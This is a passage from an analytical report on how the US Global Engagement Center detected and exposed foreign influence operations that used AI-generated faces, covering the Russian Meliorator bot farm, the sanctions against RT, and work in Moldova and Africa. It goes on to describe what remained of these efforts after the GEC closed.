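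A fake face also did not reliably indicate which side an account supported. Only five of the 25 accounts in the Ukraine study supported the Kremlin, while 17 opposed it. The Global Engagement Center suggested that the pro-Kremlin accounts used false faces to seem trustworthy and that the critics used them to protect themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but the two groups used the same kind of picture, and the analysts seem to have inferred the motive from each account's politics. One critic did state a motive, explaining in the profile that the person was fake so that the owner could discuss things that might get somebody fired. The analysts also found a large network of synthetic-face accounts that mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

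The Cuban accounts looked more like an organised effort. Thirty of them posted 156,775 tweets in under nine months, mostly in support of the government. Yet they showed few signs of automation. They were busiest between eight and ten in the evening, and they replied to other users more often than ordinary accounts in the same networks did. The analysts concluded that people were running these AI-generated personas, possibly for pay, and that the human behaviour may have been meant to avoid suspension. The study could not rule out volunteers with day jobs, who might also be most active in the evening.

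In Nicaragua, the GEC learned more from when and how often accounts posted than from its detector for synthetic faces. Analysts collected 290,000 tweets from around the municipal elections of November 2022 and found 26 accounts with synthetic faces. Half of these had already appeared in the Cuban study. Only four seemed to be in Nicaragua, and those four had posted 41 tweets in total. Some accounts posted around the clock, or as often as every seven and a half seconds, which no person does for long. The GEC still said it had no clear evidence that the government controlled the network, and described it only as working to the government's benefit.

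These studies are careful, and their modest conclusions make them more believable. They also show that analysts used the detector, which the inventory alone could not establish. But the GEC was studying one kind of fake on one platform, shortly before the technology changed.

### Video, audio and newer generators

FedScoop's *How the Global Engagement Center hopes to fight deepfakes abroad* reported in December 2024 that the GEC had not found significant use of deepfakes. The finding on the underlying slide covers only fake video and audio used for disinformation, and the slide describes synthetic profile pictures as one of the most common kinds of AI-made media on social networks. A February 2023 note likewise called deepfake videos "not an imminent concern" and proposed revisiting the question in about six months.

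This was a reasonable guess in early 2023, but the GEC had little evidence for it. Its detector worked on still pictures of faces, and staff were only beginning to look into ways of identifying fake video, so the office was likely to find few examples. The main example in the slides, in which AI-generated newsreaders for an invented company called Wolf News praised China, came from outside researchers. In November 2024, 21 months after the note, the GEC still could not focus on audio and visual material, Heilweil and Johnson reported. Its staff had warned in June 2023 that synthetic audio was improving quickly and could work well in countries where many people get their news from the radio.

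According to the February 2023 note, staff also wanted to test the face detector on other common GANs and automate reverse image searches, which analysts were doing by hand, one picture at a time. They would then build a detector for photoshopped images and perhaps one for memes. Together, the two could sort a collection of 5,000 pictures about Taiwan into memes, altered photographs and apparently genuine ones. Detectors for AI-altered video and for images from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, were longer-term goals.

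Staff put Photoshop ahead of Stable Diffusion because they thought ordinary editing was the bigger gap in what they could detect, and they had seen it in use. After a strike on a kindergarten in eastern Ukraine in 2022, someone added construction machinery to a photograph to make the damage look staged. The proposed Photoshop detector needed about three people for three to four months. The released papers do not show whether the GEC built it.

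Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, reviewed the papers for FedScoop. He thought the work was about as good as other research from the same period but "more or less obsolete by today's standards". Building detectors and using them to search for fakes still worked, he said, if the detectors could keep up. But audio deepfakes had become more common, and newer image generators had fixed the flaws of GANs. Stable Diffusion and similar programs start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A detector trained to recognise GAN flaws may miss these images.

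Later work mostly supports Lyu. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) reports that newer generators may make fakes harder to identify, though people can often still spot them. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that some generators could fool most detectors, but that some detectors could catch the output of almost every generator. An up-to-date detector was therefore possible, and the GEC's problem was that its own was out of date.

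How much this mattered depends on what foreign governments were using. *Cheap Tricks*, a review of AI-assisted influence operations by Graphika, a firm that tracks them, describes bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and AI-made profile pictures with the generator's watermark still on them. People can identify a watermarked picture without a detector, but researchers, like the agencies in 2024, may have found only the clumsier operations.

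The GEC planned to retrain its detector if the tests on other GANs showed this was necessary. The tests would have measured precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of fakes that the detector catches. In the Cuban study, 33 of 61 flags were correct, which works out to a precision of 54%, but the released papers give no figure for recall. They also contain little information about who used the studies or how, although the GEC asked readers to fill in a short survey at the end of each one.

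## The Russian AI bot farm and the GEC's work with other agencies and governments

GEC analysts usually found fake faces on a few dozen accounts at a time, and could rarely tell who ran them. In July 2024 the US Justice Department took action against nearly a thousand fake accounts and said that the Russian government was behind them. TechCentral reported that this was the first time the United States had publicly accused a foreign government of using generative AI in an influence operation. The official documents describe in unusual detail how a state automated its fake personas, but they do not mention the GEC.

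### From a television station to a bot farm

The bot farm project began at RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly called Russia Today, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*. RT's leaders wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. One of its deputy editors-in-chief, whom prosecutors called only Individual A, led development of software to create and run fake social media accounts. Others on the project began buying infrastructure for it in April 2022, hiding their names and their location in Russia.

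In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up what prosecutors called a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, who included Individual A and other RT employees, had access to the bot farm.

The posts that prosecutors published were fairly ordinary propaganda. "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis shared a video of Vladimir Putin saying that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were gifts from the Russian forces that liberated them in the Second World War. "Sue Williamson", from Gresham, posted a video claiming that far fewer foreigners were fighting for Ukraine than publicly estimated. Another account, posing as an American constituent, replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war.

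The Justice Department searched 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and seized two internet domains that supplied their email addresses. X had already suspended many of the accounts and then suspended the rest. RT's press office replied that farming was "a beloved pastime for millions of Russians".

Prosecutors argued that the FSB had broken a sanctions law by using domains from an American provider, and that the payments for them broke money-laundering laws. They did not have to show that any post was false, which avoided a dispute about free speech. But the case depended on the Russians' mistake of using an American provider. If the operators had bought their domains elsewhere, American prosecutors would have had less to seize.

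### What AI did in the bot farm

The software was called Meliorator. *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory by the FBI, the Cyber National Mission Force, and Canadian and Dutch agencies, explains how it worked. Operators used a control panel named Brigadir, which had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities could perform. A second program, Taras, was the back end.

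To make a soul, an operator chose an archetype, such as a set of political views, and could fill in other details by hand. The software generated the rest, including a location and a life story that suited the archetype. It then registered an X account for the soul and stored the identity in a database. The operator could then apply a thought to one soul or a whole group, which would like, repost or comment on other people's posts, often adding a video or a link.

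The accounts fell into three groups. Those with a photograph, a biography and stated political leanings did most of the posting. Others had little more than a user name and mainly liked what others had shared. A third group used data that a web crawler had collected from a Russian-linked website and other sources. These accounts posted a lot, gained followers and repeated disinformation from elsewhere. The FBI and its partners thought they looked the most genuine and described them as having no ties to AI.

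The clearest use of AI was in the profile photographs. The advisory is hard to interpret even on this point, because it attributes both the photographs and the biographical details to Faker, a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with imaginary people. Such tools usually pick names and addresses from lists, which doesn't require AI.

It is less clear how much of the text AI wrote. The FBI and its partners said that Meliorator could choose a message's topic and framing to suit each archetype, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, spoke of "AI-generated foreign disinformation". But the advisory does not name a language model or say what share of the posts AI wrote. In most of the published examples, the main content is a video of Putin, and prosecutors did not suggest that any of the videos were deepfakes. The accounts could also receive and answer private messages,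 but they generally avoided this because it required responding in real time, which today's chatbots could easily do.

So AI helped to invent the fake people behind the accounts, while ordinary automation seems to have run most of the accounts. In *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that Russia had used AI to lie "better, faster, and more believably". The advisory supports "faster" but does little to support "more believably", since the most believable accounts were made without AI. The GEC's face detector would not have helped detect those accounts unless they had synthetic photographs, and it would not have helped with accounts that had no photograph.

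As of June 2024, Meliorator worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. The advisory's main recommendation to social media companies was to consider checking that a human ran each account, much as banks check their customers' identities.

### The GEC's part, and the action against RT

The Justice Department credited the FBI, the Cyber National Mission Force, Canada's cyber security centre, two Dutch intelligence services, the Dutch police and X. The GEC often worked alongside these agencies and may have helped with this operation, but neither the department's announcement nor the advisory names it. Many of the fake people posed as Americans and argued with American politicians, so the case suited the FBI better than the GEC, which worked on audiences abroad.

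The GEC's role in the next action against RT is much better documented. On 13 September 2024 the State Department imposed sanctions on three organisations and two people, including RT's parent company. The U.S. State Department's *Alerting the World to RT’s Global Covert Activities* (2024) stated that the Russian government had placed a unit with cyber capabilities and intelligence ties inside RT in spring 2023. The FSB officer in the bot farm case set up the group around the same time, but the department did not connect the two, and its fact sheet mentions neither the bot farm nor AI. The fact sheet describes websites in Africa and Germany that RT secretly ran, a journalist in Paris RT had hired to run influence projects, and a crowdfunding scheme that bought equipment for Russian soldiers.

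James Rubin told reporters that day that GEC staff had spent "many, many, many weeks and months" preparing the material, according to the U.S. State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2024). He saw the sanctions as the start of a long diplomatic campaign to persuade other countries to restrict RT, modeled on the first Trump administration's campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In both cases, he said, American diplomats had to convince governments that a legal business was also a cover for intelligence work. He would not say how the government got its information, beyond pointing out that RT's own leaders had admitted taking orders from the Kremlin, so foreign governments had to take much of the evidence on trust.

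Harding complained in July that the GEC and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' office for this work, were "small and understaffed". She also thought the rules on what agencies could do were unclear, and that the government relied mostly on social media companies to keep bot farms away. The bot farm case supports her last point, because X had removed many of the accounts before the government acted. The case is weaker evidence that the GEC was too small. The bot farm had been in development or use for two years before the authorities disrupted it, but even a larger GEC would have been the wrong office to deal with it.

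### What the GEC exposed itself

The GEC's best-known exposure of 2024 concerned African Initiative, a news agency with offices in Burkina Faso and Mali. On 12 February the U.S. State Department announced that Russian intelligence services were supporting and guiding the agency. It recruited African journalists and bloggers, and some of its members came from the businesses of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. One of its first campaigns spread false stories about an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease, and the department expected the agency to spread conspiracy theories about Western drug companies next. Rubin was proudest of having exposed this plan against Western medicine early.

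African Initiative used social media accounts under its own name and others that hid their connection to it, and a popular Telegram channel often repeated its material. The department's announcement did not mention AI, and Carrie Goux's later answer about technology in the campaign was too general to establish that Russia had used AI.

The GEC had exposed a similar operation in Latin America a few months earlier. A US government editorial published by VOA claimed that the exposure had made that plan fail, but also said that Russia was using the same tactics in Africa. Exposure may have ended one network without doing much to stop the method. It probably does more damage to an operation like African Initiative than to one like Meliorator, because a journalist named in an American announcement may lose readers and work, while a bot operator can replace an exposed fake persona in moments.

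Moldova was the GEC's main example of success. In June 2024 the GEC and the British and Canadian governments exposed Russian efforts to interfere in the presidential election that October. In a September fact sheet, the State Department said RT staff had spent several years helping Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch. It also said a Russian non-profit had moved money into Moldova to buy votes while claiming to provide humanitarian aid. The department expected RT to help turn protests violent if Moscow's preferred candidate lost.

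None of this required AI either, though the campaign did use it. The evidence for that came from outside the GEC. Felix Kartte, a researcher who used to work on disinformation for the EU's diplomatic service, described how suspected Russian actors had spread deepfake videos of President Maia Sandu.

### Did exposure work?

Sandu won, and Goux told Heilweil and Johnson that the Russian networks working against Sandu had not achieved their goals. "I'm not saying there's causation here," Goux added, but she said the GEC was looking for signs that its work had contributed. She made no similar claim about Georgia, where the GEC had been less involved and the ruling party kept power.

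The contrast between Moldova and Georgia does not show much about the GEC, because the two governments behaved so differently. RFE/RL's *What Moldova And Georgia Showed Us About Pushback Against Russian Influence* reports that Moldovan officials had spent most of two years fighting Shor's influence, while Georgia's ruling party seemed less worried about accusations of a flawed vote and left the work of resisting Russian influence to civil society groups. An American warning about Russian interference is far more useful to a government that wants to stop it. The GEC may therefore have been most active where a good result was most likely anyway.

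Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025 is a slightly better test, because both the GEC and its successor had closed by then. The German Marshall Fund (2025) described an intensified Russian campaign and a quick response from Moldovan institutions, civil society and media, which exposed the interference and dismantled the networks behind it. The governing pro-European party kept its majority. Moldova could evidently manage without the GEC by 2025, though it may have learned something from the earlier joint work. The election result is a poor measure of how many people saw the propaganda, however, and DFRLab's *Foreign and domestic* (2026) reports that Russian material in Moldova reached large audiences on TikTok, X, Facebook and Telegram despite the authorities' efforts.

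The size of an operation is a poor measure too. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 (about 84%) got no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so a network that mostly fails can still have an occasional hit.

The Justice Department did not publish figures like these for the Russian bot farm, so the count of 968 accounts indicates the scale of the effort but not its results. Likes would be a doubtful measure of those results anyway, because the farm's near-empty accounts existed to supply them.

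### Shared rules, labels and records of origin

The GEC also tried to get other governments to work the same way. In January 2024 the State Department launched a framework for countering foreign information manipulation. Countries that endorsed it agreed to write national strategies, set up dedicated offices, build technical skills, support independent media and researchers, and cooperate through international bodies. Britain and Canada endorsed it with the United States on 16 February in the *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (Global Affairs Canada, 2024). The number of endorsing countries later reached 20. The State Department also signed separate agreements with individual countries, partly to train their analysts.

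The framework addressed AI mainly by committing to invest in tools that detect manipulation and to ensure that partners' systems could work together. Goux said in November 2024 that the GEC was still building a platform for governments to share data and describe tactics in the same terms. The GEC closed about five weeks later. The Meliorator advisory shows how useful such sharing can be, but police, intelligence and cyber agencies produced it, apparently without needing the GEC's platform.

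Rubin proposed labeling material that came from the Chinese or Russian government but hid its source. He argued that every government should be free to give its views as long as it admitted they were its own. He wanted covert Russian stories to carry the equivalent of a "made-in-the-Kremlin stamp", and said this was all he knew how to do without interfering with a free press. Labeling suited the GEC because it had no power to remove material. But someone has to discover the source first, and Rubin expected AI to make that harder.

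In content authentication, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing where the file came from and what has changed. If someone later alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A missing record proves very little, because most files have never had one.

On 20 November 2024 the State Department announced a task force to promote content authentication abroad. The department's *United States Interagency Task Force to Advance International Engagement on Content Authentication* (2024) says the task force would work with other governments on technical standards, training and public awareness. MeriTalk reported that it was also meant to apply these methods to the US government's own material, so that people could trust official communications, but that it was unclear which agencies would join. Neither account names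 the GEC. In an interview published two days before the announcement, Goux had said the GEC hoped to work with other agencies on labelling and authenticating content "as AI grows", which suggests interest but doesn't establish that the GEC had a role in the task force.

Content authentication would have done little against the bot farm, because a genuine video of Putin would pass no matter who posted it. The deception was presenting Ricardo Abbott as a real person, which Rubin's label would have addressed directly.

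### What survived the GEC

The agreements with individual countries lasted about a year. Rubin estimated that 22 countries in Europe and Africa had signed one, according to Meduza's *U.S. tells Europe it’s ending cooperation on combating foreign disinformation* (2025). The officials who revealed the U.S. withdrawal in September 2025 were all European, so the status of the African agreements is less clear.

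In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center too, and move its core functions to other parts of her office. The European Union's foreign policy research institute (EUISS, 2025) described the American government as dismantling its defences against disinformation at home.

Officials who had criticised the GEC later took up some of its aims. In spring 2026, less than a year after closing the GEC's successor, Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American embassies to counter foreign propaganda, according to Common Dreams, citing the Guardian. The cable's goals included exposing what adversaries were doing and supporting local voices friendly to the United States. It told diplomats to work with the military's psychological operations unit and recommended Community Notes, a feature that lets X's users add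 corrections to one another's posts.

The cable counted messages that "shift blame to the United States" as part of the problem. That category is broader than the covert activity Rubin wanted to label, because a foreign government can blame the United States openly, and sometimes correctly. Community Notes can help correct a false claim, but its volunteers cannot see the login records that might reveal a bot farm.

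In late August 2026, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including complaints that data centres were raising electricity prices. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, welcomed the news as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". Around the same time, she was leaking GEC documents that she said showed "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election.

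DiResta, who helped run the research coalition that received the GEC's reports in 2020, disputed both claims. She wrote that the GEC had sent the coalition 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and had not asked in any of the 15 for anyone to be censored. The coalition referred nine of the tips to social media companies, which made their own decisions. She has an interest in the matter, but she linked to the full documents so that readers could check.

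She also did not think that exposing foreign networks was new. Twitter and other companies had done it for years and had often given outside researchers the data. Her former team at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such networks between 2019 and 2024. The researchers sometimes found that the evidence did not support the company's account of who was responsible, or that almost nobody had paid attention to the posts.
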